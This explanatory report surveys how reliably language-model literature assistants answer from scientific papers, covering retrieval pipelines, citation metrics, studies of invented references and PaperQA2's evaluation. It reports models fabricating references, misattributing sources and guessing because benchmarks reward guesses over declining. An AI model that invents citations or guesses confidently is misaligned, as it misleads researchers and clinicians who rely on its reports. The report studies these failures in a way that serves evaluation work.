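# How reliable are language models at answering from the scientific literature?

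## What a grounded answer is and how its reliability is measured

A literature assistant is a system built on a language model that answers questions or writes reviews from scientific papers. A language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to continue any text it is given. Researchers use literature assistants to find papers, get quick answers on points outside their specialty and draft literature reviews. The output usually looks like a review article, with fluent paragraphs and a citation every sentence or two. Some statements come from papers the system has just fetched and others from what the model retained from its training, but the two kinds look the same on the page.

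A statement is *grounded* when the documents supplied to the model support it. A *hallucination* is a statement or reference that the model presents as sourced but that no source supports. Other papers use these words differently, or use other words for the same things. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (Schreieder, Schopf and Färber, 2025) reviewed 134 papers on generating text with evidence and found inconsistent terminology and some 300 evaluation metrics. Two published error rates may therefore measure different things.

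### From a question to a cited answer

Most literature assistants use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which fetches passages from documents and gives them to the model before it answers. For example, someone might ask whether a short afternoon nap improves memory in people over 65. *OpenScholar* (Asai, He and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that is open enough for readers to follow this question from start to finish.

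To prepare for questions, the OpenScholar team split the main text of 45 million open-access papers into 250-word blocks and attached the paper's title to each block, which gave 234 million passages. A program called a retriever then converted each passage into a list of numbers, with similar lists for passages on similar subjects. When the nap question arrives, the retriever converts it in the same way and picks the 100 passages whose lists are closest to it. The system also sends keywords to Semantic Scholar, a search engine for papers, and runs a web search limited to academic sites. If a paper from the web search is not open access, the system adds only its abstract to the passages.

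Closeness is a crude test, and a passage about naps in toddlers might well pass it. So a reranker, a slower model that reads the question and a passage together, scores each candidate for relevance. OpenScholar selects the best passages, taking at most three from any one paper and giving some weight to the paper's citation count. The language model then uses the question and these passages to write a draft, citing specific passages. It comments on the draft, searches again if a comment identifies a gap, and rewrites. Finally, it checks whether the statements that need a citation have adequate support and adds any missing citations.

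Schreieder and colleagues point out that standard RAG does not cite the documents it retrieves unless its builders extend it to do so. Some systems also reverse the usual order, writing the answer first and looking for sources afterwards. *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) tested both orders with that year's ChatGPT on ambiguous factual questions. When given five Wikipedia passages, the model produced 40.4% of the expected short answers, and its citations fully supported 73.6% of its statements. When it answered from memory and a retriever then attached the best-matching passage to each statement, it still produced 38.3% of the expected answers, but the citations supported only 26.7% of the statements. Models have improved a great deal since, so these percentages are out of date, but a citation added afterwards still shows only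 that the source resembles the statement, not that the statement came from it.

Errors can occur at any of these steps. *Attribution Techniques for Mitigating Hallucinated Information in RAG Systems* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) divides them into retrieval errors, such as outdated or irrelevant passages, and generation errors, where the model misreads good passages or reasons badly from them. If the nap answer is wrong because the retriever found only studies of students, using a better model to write the answer will not fix it.

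### Existence, support and truth

A reader of a cited statement can ask whether the cited work exists, whether it supports the statement, and whether the statement is true. In *When fluency outpaces provenance*, a conceptual article on health information, Peng and Feng (2026) list similar questions, but their last is whether the source is adequate for the reader's situation. They think a citation often shows only that the source exists, and not always reliably. They also suggest that when checking takes a lot of work, merely seeing a citation may lead people to stop checking. This is plausible, but they have not tested it.

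Existence is the easiest of these to check. A citation to a work that does not exist is an *invented reference*, and a search of a library catalogue will usually expose it. Someone has to read the source to find an *unsupported citation*, which cites a real work that does not support the statement. *Hallucination-Free? (2024)*, a study of commercial legal research tools, gives an example from Lexis+ AI, a tool that uses RAG. When asked for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, the tool named a real case and cited it correctly, but Wilgarten could not have written the opinion. The vendor had advertised its linked citations as free of hallucination, which was true only in that the links led to real documents.

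*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) provides a standard test for support. A source P supports a statement s if an ordinary reader would affirm the sentence "According to P, s". The reader may make some inferences. For example, a passage that gives George Harrison's birth date as 25 February 1943 and the release of his first solo album as November 1968 supports the statement that he was 25 when the album came out, even though it doesn't state his age. The test doesn't assess whether P is right, because Rashkin and colleagues treat the quality of the source as a separate matter that needs its own measure.

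A statement can therefore be supported by its source and still be false. Suppose that one of the passages fetched for the nap question comes from an (invented) trial in which nappers appeared to recall more words than non-nappers because the analyst had accidentally swapped the two groups' labels. The assistant writes that napping improved recall, and cites the trial. The statement is grounded but false, and comparing it with the source won't reveal the mistake because the source contains the same mistake.

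Suppose the same answer also says that older people get less deep sleep than young adults. This is true but ungrounded, because it came from the model's training and none of the fetched passages contains it. If the assistant cites the nap trial for it, the citation does not support the statement, and a reader who looks it up will be either confused or falsely reassured. A test that only marks answers right or wrong cannot detect this problem. *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs (2026)* raises this objection to tests of geographic question answering, which give the same mark to a model that used the supplied text and to one that ignored it and happened to be right.

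Faithfully repeating bad sources is a practical problem because retracted papers stay in circulation. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three models without internet access the titles and abstracts of 161 prominent retracted articles. In 82% to 88% of cases, depending on the model, the reply was that the article had not been retracted. Access to search does not solve the problem. In mid-2025, Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, asked nine free tools, most of them general chatbots, for overviews of the topics of 15 retracted articles. Microsoft Copilot included the retracted article without a warning for 2 of the 15 topics, and SciSpace, a product made for researchers, did so for 8. Newer versions may do better, but the remedy has to include checking whether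 a source has been retracted, because a tool that reads more accurately will still repeat a retracted paper's claims.

Labenbacher and colleagues, who work in a hospital anaesthesia department, regard this as a patient safety issue because data from retracted studies can distort clinical conclusions. Zhao and colleagues also consider hallucination a threat to both safety and reliability in fields such as health care and law.

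*Hallucination-Free?*, the legal study, defines its terms differently from this report, which affects its numbers. It counts a response as hallucinated if it contains any factual error or cites a source that does not support it. The swapped-label answer would count as a hallucination in that study but not under the definition given above. The study also uses "grounded" more strictly. It requires the source to be law that governs the question, so a faithful summary of a case from the wrong jurisdiction does not count as grounded.

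### Counting answers and counting citations

Three rates describe a system's performance when every question has a known right answer. *Abstention* means declining to answer because the system found insufficient evidence.

- Answer precision = correct answers ÷ questions the system chose to answer
- Accuracy = correct answers ÷ all questions asked
- Abstention rate = questions declined ÷ all questions asked

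Accuracy therefore equals answer precision multiplied by (1 − abstention rate). Skarlinski, Cox and colleagues (2024), in *Language Agents Achieve Superhuman Synthesis of Scientific Knowledge*, report an answer precision of 85.2% and an accuracy of 66.0% for PaperQA2, a literature assistant that declined 21.9% of its questions. Quoted separately, these figures give very different impressions of the same system. Answer precision is also easy to inflate, since a system can score 100% by answering only the question it finds easiest.

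A written review has no single right answer to mark, so evaluators look at its statements and citations instead:

- Citation precision = cited statements that the cited source supports ÷ all cited statements
- Citation recall = statements with a citation that supports them ÷ all statements that need support

Suppose an answer makes 10 statements that all need support. Eight have a citation, and the cited source supports the statement in 6 of those 8. Citation precision, the share of citations that support their statements, is 6/8, or 75%. Citation recall, the share of statements that have support, is 6/10, or 60%. The answer does not count as fully supported, because four statements lack support. If the assistant deleted the two bad citations but kept the statements, citation precision would rise to 6/6, or 100%, and the reader would be no better informed. Citation recall would stay at 60%,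 which is a reason to ask for both measures.

Skarlinski and colleagues use "precision" for two different measures. The first is the 85.2% above. The second, later in the same paper, is the share of cited statements in a set of encyclopedia-style articles that were supported, which was 86.1%. The two figures have different denominators and are close only by coincidence.

"Citation precision" has more than one formula. Many researchers count individual citations rather than cited statements. In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) compute it as (F + P)/N, where N is the number of citations and F is the number that fully support their statement. P is the number that support only part of their statement, counted only when the statement's citations together support all of it and none does so alone. Gao and colleagues instead give a citation a score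 of zero if its statement lacks full support, or if the citation cannot support the statement alone but the remaining citations can.

These formulas for citation precision can give very different results. Suppose an answer states that "napping improves recall and shortens reaction times" and cites three papers, two that show only the effect on recall and one that shows only the effect on reaction times. By the formula of Liu and colleagues, all three citations count, so citation precision is 100%. By the formula of Gao and colleagues, both recall citations score zero because either one could be removed without weakening the support for the statement, so citation precision is 33%. *On the Capacity of Citation Generation by Large Language Models (2024)* introduces another version, on the grounds that the formula of Gao and colleagues can overly penalise answers with many citations.

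Recall has a similar difficulty in its denominator, because somebody must decide which statements need support. Liu and colleagues include every statement about the external world, even "The Pope is Catholic". *On the Capacity of Citation Generation by Large Language Models* exempts common knowledge and linking sentences. The same text scores lower under the stricter rule. Either a trained person or a language model, called a model judge, may decide whether a source supports a statement.

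### From statements to whole answers

The citation measures so far apply to parts of an answer, but a researcher who pastes a paragraph into a grant application wants to know how often every statement in it is supported. Small error rates add up quickly. If an answer has 20 statements and each independently has a 0.95 chance of being supported, the probability that all 20 are supported is 0.95^20, or about 0.36. For nine in ten such answers to be fully supported, each statement would need a chance of about 0.995.

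Real data allow a rough check on the independence assumption. In *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026) tested eight RAG systems on legal questions and measured both the share of claims that were hallucinated and the share of answers containing at least one such claim. They counted a claim as hallucinated if the evidence contradicted it or failed to support it. On questions about the European Union's data protection regulation, one system built on OpenAI's GPT-5 averaged 17.9 claims per answer. Only 1.5% of its claims were hallucinated, yet 20.1% of its answers contained at least one. The independence formula predicts about 24%, which is fairly close. The formula is much less accurate for a system built on Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, answering questions on a French-language civil code. That system averaged 6.1 claims per answer,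 with 17.9% of them hallucinated, so the formula predicts hallucinations in about 70% of answers, but the observed figure was 45.8%.

The likely reason is that errors cluster. When retrieval goes wrong, several statements in the same answer tend to be wrong, while other answers have no errors. Of the 77 affected answers from the Llama system, 44 had two or more hallucinated claims. *Not Wrong, But Untrue (2025)*, a small study of chatbots answering questions about supplied documents, found the same pattern: 12 of 40 responses contained a hallucination, and the affected responses from Google's Gemini averaged four hallucinations each. Clustering makes the 36% in the example above too pessimistic for many systems. It also means that an answer with errors often contains more of them than the average rate would suggest.

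The length of an answer also affects how likely it is to contain an error. In the data of Das and colleagues, a GPT-4 system hallucinated 3.0% of its claims on the data protection questions, twice the rate of the GPT-5 system, but wrote only 6.9 claims per answer. As a result, 20.1% of its answers contained an error, the same share as for the GPT-5 system. A system can therefore improve its answer-level score just by writing less. *From Relevant Memories to Sufficient Evidence (2026)*, which compares systems that answer questions about past conversations, links part of the improvement in full groundedness to differences in length. In that comparison, an answer could also be fully grounded and still leave out items the question asked for.

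## 2022 to 2023: models that answered from memory and invented references

The language models released to the public in late 2022 answered questions without consulting any documents. They generated everything, including the reference list, from what they had retained from training, and many of the references did not exist.

### Galactica

Meta released a public demo of a model called Galactica on 15 November 2022. According to VentureBeat's *What Meta learned from Galactica* (2023), its training data included 48 million scientific papers, and Meta promoted it as a tool for summarising literature, solving mathematical problems, and writing encyclopedia articles and scientific code. The developers' abstract, reprinted in *LitLLMs, LLMs for Literature Review* (2024), also lists reference material and knowledge bases among the data. The developers thought scientists had more literature than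 they could use and that search engines alone could not organise it, and they hoped a language model could. One encouraging result was Galactica's score of 68.2% on a test of technical equations, against 49.0% for the then-latest version of OpenAI's GPT-3.

Meta took the Galactica demo down on 17 November, after what Slashdot's *Meta's Latest Large Language Model Survived Only Three Days Online* called "intense criticism". Critics objected that the output sounded plausible even when it was wrong. In coverage that World Culture Pictorial reposted, the biologist Carl Bergstrom compared the demo to a game in which someone writes half a sentence and lets autocomplete finish the story. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, complained in a post that Stuff (2022) reproduces that it was "no longer possible to have some fun by casually misusing it". *Meta released and quickly withdrew a demo of its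 Galactica language model*, a newsletter from the education company DeepLearning.AI, praised the research but wanted a more thorough assessment of the risks before release.

*Galactica* (2022) tested whether a language model could name the right paper to cite. The developers gave the model a phrase such as "In this paper we use ResNet method", followed by a marker that opens a reference, and the model had to name the paper that introduced ResNet. One test set had 644 pairs of concepts and papers from machine learning, and another had 110 from other fields. Galactica answered by continuing the text, without looking anything up. The developers compared it with retrieval systems, which can pick the wrong paper but only from those in their index. They also reported that the distribution of Galactica's citations was closer to the real one in larger versions of the model. But a model can cite famous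 papers about as often as scientists do and still get a particular reference wrong.

### The first counts of invented references

OpenAI released ChatGPT two weeks after Galactica, and researchers soon began to count the references ChatGPT invented. *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT* (Walters and Wilder, 2023) lists six early studies, in which 51% of 732 references did not exist. Rates in individual studies ranged from 17% to 94%, but the 94% came from a geography study with only 18 references.

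Their own study was larger than most of these and compared two versions of ChatGPT. In the first week of April 2023, they asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each to write a paper of about 2,000 words, with at least five scholarly sources, on each of 42 topics. The topics were typical of first-year writing courses at American universities, such as the health effects of e-cigarettes and the original purpose of Stonehenge. The resulting 84 papers contained 636 references.

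Walters and Wilder then searched for each work in Google Scholar, PubMed, library catalogues and other sources. They counted a work as real if they found a match or near-match for both title and authors, so a real article with the wrong journal name counted as an error rather than an invention. If they still couldn't find a work, they checked the relevant issue of the journal and the publisher's website.

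| Type of work cited | GPT-3.5: share invented | GPT-4: share invented |
|---|---|---|
| All works | 55% of 222 | 18% of 414 |
| Journal articles | 73% of 128 | 18% of 255 |
| Books | 23% of 78 | 8% of 126 |
| Book chapters | 70% of 10 | 70% of 23 |
| Websites | 50% of 6 | 10% of 10 |

GPT-4 invented a much smaller share of its references, but it cited nearly twice as many works per paper, so the average number of invented references per paper fell much less, from 2.9 with GPT-3.5 to 1.8 with GPT-4. Among the references to real works, 43% of GPT-3.5's and 24% of GPT-4's had a substantive error, such as a wrong year or page number. Overall, only about 26% of GPT-3.5's references and 62% of GPT-4's were both real and free of such errors.

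These figures cover only whether the cited works exist and whether their bibliographic details are correct. Walters and Wilder found every cited work at least broadly relevant to its topic, but they did not check whether it supported the sentence that cited it. The topics were also easy, because they deliberately chose ones like those of undergraduate essays and avoided specialised science.

Walters and Wilder cite several earlier reports that ChatGPT often gave wrong answers when users asked it whether a citation was correct. In one of the 84 papers, though, GPT-3.5 added a note that the references were samples and did not represent actual sources.

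### How a plausible reference arises

A language model writes a reference the way it writes any other text, by repeatedly choosing a likely next piece of a word. Suppose someone asks for a paper on naps and memory in older people. From the enormous number of references it has seen, the model has learned the format (surnames and initials, a year, a title, a journal, a volume and page numbers), which words tend to appear in titles about sleep, and which journals publish on it. It can use these patterns to complete a reference whether or not it has retained a particular paper. The title may be real if it has, but otherwise it will only resemble a real one.

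The errors that Walters and Wilder found fit this account. Only 2% of the invented articles named a journal that did not exist, since journal names recur constantly in the training data. In references to real works, GPT-3.5 got the title wrong in 6% of cases, but it got the volume, issue or page numbers, which follow no pattern a model could use to work them out, wrong in 34% of the articles and chapters. *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, a later study of GPT-4o, similarly found that in references to real papers on mental health, some details were wrong more often than others. The DOI, a string of characters that identifies one publication, was wrong in 36.2% of journal references, and the author list in 14.9%.

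In *GhostCite*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models for the same reference lists several times. They scored stability as 1 minus the ratio of distinct titles to total references, so a model that always gave the same few papers would score close to 1. The best model scored 0.58 for real references, and no model scored above 0.23 for invented ones. The real references that models repeated most often were famous papers. It seems that models recall well-known papers, but when they invent references, they make up different ones each time.

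OpenAI researchers and a colleague at Georgia Tech have tried to derive how often this should happen. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, start from a simpler task, which is to sort statements into valid and invalid ones when half are valid and half are plausible errors. Any language model can do this task after a fashion: count a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. They prove that

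error rate when writing ≥ 2 × error rate when sorting − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements, and δ measures the model's miscalibration, which is roughly how far its probabilities are from the frequencies in its training text. The first stage of training, learning to predict text, tends to make δ small. For birthdays, |V|/|E| is also small, because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. If the training data don't contain someone's birthday, no method of sorting right dates from wrong ones can do much better than chance. The sorting error rate is then near one half, and the bound on the writing error is near 1.

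A related result concerns facts that appear exactly once in the training data. For example, if 20% of the birthdays there appear only once, a model that has completed only this first stage of training should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), which presents an earlier version of the theory, gives references to non-existent articles as its first example of the problem.

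In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a later version of the work, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) doubt that models invent references because most papers appear only once in the training data. They point out that authors publish in order to be noticed, so a paper's title usually also appears on personal pages, CVs and preprint servers, and in other papers' references. They suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database filled from the same data. They base their argument on how publishing works and did not count how often titles appear. Frequency probably still matters, since the models in *GhostCite* readily recalled famous papers. The theorem about one-off facts does not apply to a title that appears five times, but a model may still learn that title badly.

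The theorems also do not prove that hallucination is inevitable, because they apply to a calibrated model that has had only the first stage of training. OpenAI's summary of *Why language models hallucinate* for general readers stresses that a finished model can decline to answer, but this leaves unexplained why models so seldom do.

### Why guessing pays

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Guessing can therefore raise a model's score but never lower it. Developers use test scores to choose between models and training methods, so they tend to choose models that guess.

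Kalai and colleagues propose to charge for mistakes and to state the charge in the question. A right answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is a threshold between 0 and 1. If the model's answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is

p × 1 − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Answering is worthwhile when this is greater than 0, the score for declining. Multiplying through by (1 − t) gives p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t. The term −pt appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves p > t. A model should therefore answer only when its confidence exceeds the threshold. Thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9 correspond to penalties of 1, 3 and 9 points. (The 2025 paper misprints the second penalty as 2.)

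Suppose a model can give a reference that is 30% likely to be right. Under ordinary grading, where t is 0 and wrong answers lose no points, giving the reference scores 0.3 points on average and declining scores 0. When t is 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points, so giving the reference scores an average of 0.3 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8 points, and the model should decline.

In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked three models for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation (*Probabilistic and on-line methods in machine learning*, Carnegie Mellon, 2001). ChatGPT (GPT-4o) gave a different title and the year 2002. DeepSeek gave another title and placed the dissertation at Harvard in 2005, and Meta's Llama gave a third and placed it at MIT in 2007. All three incorrect titles would look normal in a bibliography.

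Grading could be to blame for models' guessing, since it does reward guesses. Of ten popular tests the researchers examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave only partial credit. They also describe a case where accuracy would mislead a developer because, unlike answer precision, it treats a refusal and a mistake as equally bad. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost everything and got more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini declined often and made many fewer errors, yet o4-mini had slightly higher accuracy.

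In the 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues tried a simple remedy on four leading models. Each model answered a question twice and declined if the two answers disagreed. With Google's Gemini 3 Pro, this cut errors but lowered accuracy from 0.71 to 0.61, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the question stated a penalty of 1 point for mistakes, the same remedy raised the score from 0.46 to 0.55. At stated penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models were still overconfident. Without the remedy, they scored below zero and would have done better by declining every question.

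This experiment changed the prompts and the scoring but not the training. It shows that accuracy scores discourage a useful remedy, but it does not show how many invented references would disappear if developers trained and selected models under different rules. The argument also applies to models that can search, because a guess still scores higher than a refusal when the search finds nothing.

### Training on more science

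Galactica's developers had hoped that a model trained on scientific text would be good at science. Several groups have since fine-tuned general-purpose models on scientific text, which means training them further on a narrower collection. In *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?*, Abu Ahmad, Rauscher and colleagues (2026) compared such models with the general models they came from. They asked 18 models to write a 200-word paragraph on each of 2,500 scientific concepts from five broad fields, and then to list relevant references. The prompts supplied no documents.

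To score the references, they looked up each title or DOI in Crossref, a large register of publications, and accepted a title that was at least 90% similar. The score is the harmonic mean of the share of references that were real and the number of real references divided by five, the typical number per answer (with a maximum of 1). A model therefore could not do well by giving a single safe reference.

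All seven scientific models scored lower than the general models they were built on. The 32-billion-parameter version of S1-Base scored 0.231, against 0.373 for its Qwen3 base, and OpenScholar's model scored 0.327, against 0.400 for its Llama base. The smallest SciTulu model scored 0.013, but its base also scored low, at 0.059.

In the paragraphs, the scientific models' claims had slightly less support in the evidence on average than those of their base models, although OpenScholar's model did better than its base on one of the two measures. Abu Ahmad and colleagues also report that the scientific models used slightly more assertive wording while assigning lower probabilities to their own text, although both SciLitLLM models were slightly less assertive than their bases.

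They suggest that fine-tuning may overwrite facts the model already had, or may teach the style of scientific papers faster than the content. They did not test these explanations, and the models' developers trained them in different ways, so the study cannot rule out that a better fine-tuning method would help. But it is evidence against the idea that training on more papers will by itself stop a model from inventing references. The finding about references is the best supported in the study, since it held in every pair and a manual check of 115 references agreed with the automatic scoring in 90% of cases.

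### Why the rates differ so much

*GhostCite* has the widest range of results. Xu and colleagues asked the 13 models, released between December 2024 and September 2025, for references in 40 fields of computer science. Half of the models' 332,000 or so usable references did not exist. The share of nonexistent references was 14.2% for DeepSeek-V3.1, 21.8% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, 50.9% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 94.9% for Tencent's Hunyuan-A13B. Asai and colleagues had earlier reported 78 to 90% for GPT-4o without retrieval. Newer models have since replaced most of these, but the reasons the rates differ still help in interpreting such figures.

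The prompt probably matters most. Xu and colleagues told the models to provide exactly 10, 20 or 30 references, to make them "realistic and credible", and never to return an empty list. A model that could name only four suitable papers therefore still had to list at least 10. These instructions made the models comparable but gave them no option to decline. Xu and colleagues describe their rates as a controlled baseline, not an estimate of everyday use.

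*Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5*, a study based on orthopaedic treatment guidelines, tested the default version of ChatGPT that ordinary users see. Of its 2,736 references, 195 (7.1%) did not exist, about one seventh of the rate for GPT-5 in *GhostCite*. The two studies differed in prompt, subject and software, so the gap cannot be attributed to any one of these.

References with recent dates were much more likely to be invented. In *GhostCite*, 27.6% of the references dated 2000 did not exist, compared with 98.8% of those dated 2025. Training data can't include papers published after it was collected, and it contains few mentions of papers published in the year before. These models are therefore least reliable for finding the latest work on a subject.

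The rate also varied by field. Averaged over the 13 models, it was 28.8% in computational linguistics, a field with many famous recent papers, and 80.2% in digital libraries. Even DeepSeek's rate ranged from 2.6% in computer vision to 52.5% in a miscellaneous category. Part of this variation may come from the prompt, which asked for references related to an example paper, because some examples may have been more obscure than others. In artificial intelligence, every reference from xAI's Grok 4 was invalid, and most combined pieces of the example papers.

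A field's high share of real references can also mislead, because real references may be irrelevant. Abu Ahmad and colleagues found the highest share of real references in the arts and humanities. But when they checked 35 real references by hand, the 10 that had nothing to do with the topic were all from the arts and humanities.

Studies define failure differently. *GhostCite* compares titles only, so a real title with the wrong authors passes. Walters and Wilder required both title and authors to match approximately. The orthopaedic study checked seven details of each reference. Only 7.1% of its references were invented, but fewer than half were correct in every detail.

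Xu and colleagues also turned on web search and step-by-step reasoning together, and found no consistent benefit. GPT-5's rate even rose from 42.5% to 59.0%. But they used settings on a third-party service, which may not have activated the search tools that the models' own developers provide, so the result is weak evidence about how systems perform when they fetch papers before answering.

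## From 2023: retrieving papers and declining to answer

A system that fetches real papers before it answers can cite those instead of inventing references, but they may have nothing to do with its answer. Munikoti, Acharya and colleagues (2024) at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government research centre, found an extreme case of this in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models in Scientific Document Reasoning*. They trained ATLAS, a small language model with its own retriever, to name a paper's field from its title and abstract. ATLAS fetched passages from a collection of 354 million before answering, and the researchers checked whether these could serve as evidence for the answer.

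ATLAS named the field correctly for 84.4% of the papers, but only about 6% of the passages it fetched came from the same field as the paper. The collection covers 19 fields, so picking passages at random would have done about as well. For a paper on genes related to Alzheimer's disease, ATLAS correctly answered "Biology" but returned passages about a vanished island in Mississippi, the medieval world and a pollution-control system for burning coal. The top 20 passages were also exactly the same for different papers.

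They call this "fabricated evidence", although the passages were real and merely irrelevant. A version of ATLAS that they trained from scratch on scientific text did no better, at 5%. One likely reason is that the task did not require evidence. T5, which has no retriever, got 83.3% right from the title and abstract alone, so ATLAS had little to gain in training from retrieving useful passages. The result may not carry over to questions that depend on a particular paper, but it does show that a model can answer correctly without good retrieval. Testing retrieval requires questions that a model can answer only by finding the right paper.

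### How PaperQA2 works

Skarlinski and colleagues wrote such questions and used them to develop PaperQA2, the successor to a 2023 system called PaperQA. Most of them work at FutureHouse, a non-profit research organisation in San Francisco. PaperQA2 is an agent, meaning a language model chooses which tool to use next and can go back to an earlier one if the results are poor. Its four tools search for papers, gather evidence, follow citations and generate an answer.

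Paper search takes keywords and a range of years. For the question about naps and memory in people over 65, the agent might enter "daytime nap memory older adults, 2010-2024". The tool sends this to services such as Semantic Scholar, which by default return 12 candidate papers. The tool then splits the full text of each paper it can access into overlapping chunks.

The "gather evidence" step first picks the 30 chunks that most resemble the question. A language model then reads each chunk separately, summarises anything that might help answer the question, and scores the chunk's relevance out of 10. Each summary has 200 to 400 tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with about 2,250 for a typical chunk, so the system can consider many more papers. But the model that writes the final answer receives the summaries and not the original passages, so it can repeat a mistake in a summary.

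Citation traversal starts from the papers whose summaries scored at least 8. It collects the papers they cite and the papers that cite them, then keeps only those linked to at least a third of the starting papers. The tool adds at most 12 of these to the collection.

The Generate Answer tool gives the best summaries, 15 by default, to a language model, which writes an answer and cites a source for each part. The model is instructed to reply "I cannot answer" if the evidence is insufficient. The agent can then search again or stop. For each question, PaperQA2 used an average of 14.5 papers and cost $1 to $3.

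### The LitQA2 questions

The test set, LitQA2, has 248 multiple-choice questions about biology. The researchers and paid experts wrote them from papers less than three years old. Each answer had to be in the main text of a paper but not in its title or abstract, and ideally nowhere else in the literature, so in practice the questions asked about obscure intermediate findings. The writers took wrong options from the same area, such as other genes in the paper. They often tried drafts on ChatGPT and Google Scholar to make sure the answer was not easy to find, and they dropped any question that a person or an AI system answered from a different source.

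Every question includes the option "Insufficient information to answer this question". This is the correct choice for the few questions that the literature does not answer. For the rest, it lets a system decline when it has not found the paper. Researchers often face the same situation, when a search finds nothing or no relevant study exists. The option also distinguishes answer precision from accuracy, which would be identical if systems had to answer every question.

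For comparison, nine people who had or were working towards a PhD in biology or a related science gave 266 answers between them. They had about a week for each set of 20 questions and could use any online tools and any journals their institutions subscribed to. The researchers asked them not to use AI tools but could not enforce this.

### Half as many wrong answers

PaperQA2 had an answer precision of 85.2% and an accuracy of 66.0%. It declined to answer 21.9% of the questions and got about 12% wrong. The experts had an answer precision of 73.8% and an accuracy of 67.7%. Dividing their accuracy by their answer precision shows that they answered about 92% of the questions, so they declined about 8% and got about 24% wrong. In the same table, the original PaperQA had an answer precision of 76.5% and an accuracy of 36.7%.

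| Per 100 LitQA2 questions | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaperQA | 37 | 11 | 52 |
| PaperQA2 | 66 | 12 | 22 |
| Paid experts | 68 | 24 | 8 |

PaperQA2 answered about two fewer questions correctly per 100 than the experts, a difference well within chance. But it gave half as many wrong answers, because it declined to answer 14 more questions per 100.

Declining only helps if a system declines questions it is likely to get wrong. If the experts had skipped another 14 questions per 100 at random, they would have lost about 10 right answers and 4 wrong ones, and their answer precision would still have been 74%. PaperQA2 must have mostly declined questions it would otherwise have got wrong, which is a useful ability but a different one from finding more answers.

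The payment scheme also gave the experts a reason to guess. They received $3 to $6 per completed question, plus a bonus for each right answer that grew with their overall score. Skarlinski and colleagues mention no deduction for wrong answers, so an unsure expert would probably have earned more by guessing than by choosing "insufficient information". The same incentive leads language models to guess, but PaperQA2 had instructions to decline. The researchers call its precision "superhuman", but some of the gap between its precision and the experts' may come from the payment scheme. A fairer comparison would have deducted money for the experts' wrong answers.

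### Which parts matter

The comparison with the original PaperQA gives more support to the idea that PaperQA2 is better at retrieval. Out of every 100 questions, PaperQA declined to answer 52 and PaperQA2 declined 22. PaperQA2 got 29 more right and only one more wrong, so better retrieval replaced refusals with right answers and added almost no errors.

To find out which parts were responsible, the researchers removed or changed them one at a time. The summaries had the clearest effect, since accuracy fell sharply when the system passed the original chunks straight to the final model. But accuracy was lower still when GPT-3.5-Turbo or the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 wrote the summaries, so their quality matters. Accuracy also rose as the number of chunks the summarising model read increased from 1 to 10, with smaller gains up to 30.

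Replacing the agent with a fixed sequence of search, evidence and answer also lowered accuracy. The researchers attribute the drop to losing the agent's ability to revise its keywords after seeing how many relevant papers it has found. However, the agent did not revise them very often, averaging only 1.26 searches per question in the most accurate runs.

Citation traversal helped the system find the paper that the question writer had used. It also seemed to raise accuracy, but the increase was not statistically significant (p = 0.069). Better software for extracting text from PDFs made no significant difference, probably because most LitQA2 questions need just one passage of ordinary text.

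The researchers expected that giving the final model more summaries would raise accuracy, because the summaries would more often include the key passage, but lower precision by adding distractions. Instead, accuracy was highest with 5 summaries and precision with 15. The researchers do not explain why. Perhaps a model with more evidence is more likely to detect that none of it answers the question.

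### Writing encyclopedia articles

Because multiple-choice questions do not test how well a system writes, the researchers built WikiCrow, which uses PaperQA2 to write Wikipedia-style articles about human genes. They used it to produce 240 articles on genes that already had a substantial Wikipedia page. Four experts graded a sample of statements from the WikiCrow and Wikipedia articles without knowing which source each came from. They judged whether the cited source supported each statement, not whether the statement was true. A statement with several sentences failed if any one of them was unsupported.

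| | WikiCrow | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Statements that the experts could grade | 171 | 169 |
| Cited and supported | 142 | 104 |
| Cited but not supported | 23 | 42 |
| No citation | 6 | 23 |
| Citation precision | 86.1% | 71.2% |

WikiCrow did better on every line. The researchers then sorted the unsupported statements by type of error. In 12 of WikiCrow's and 26 of Wikipedia's, the text contradicted its sources, went too far beyond them or had no support in them. Most of the others (10 and 16) were probably true but cited the wrong source or one that was too broad, such as the front page of a database. Only the difference in the first group was statistically significant, so WikiCrow's lead seems to come mainly from reading its sources more accurately.

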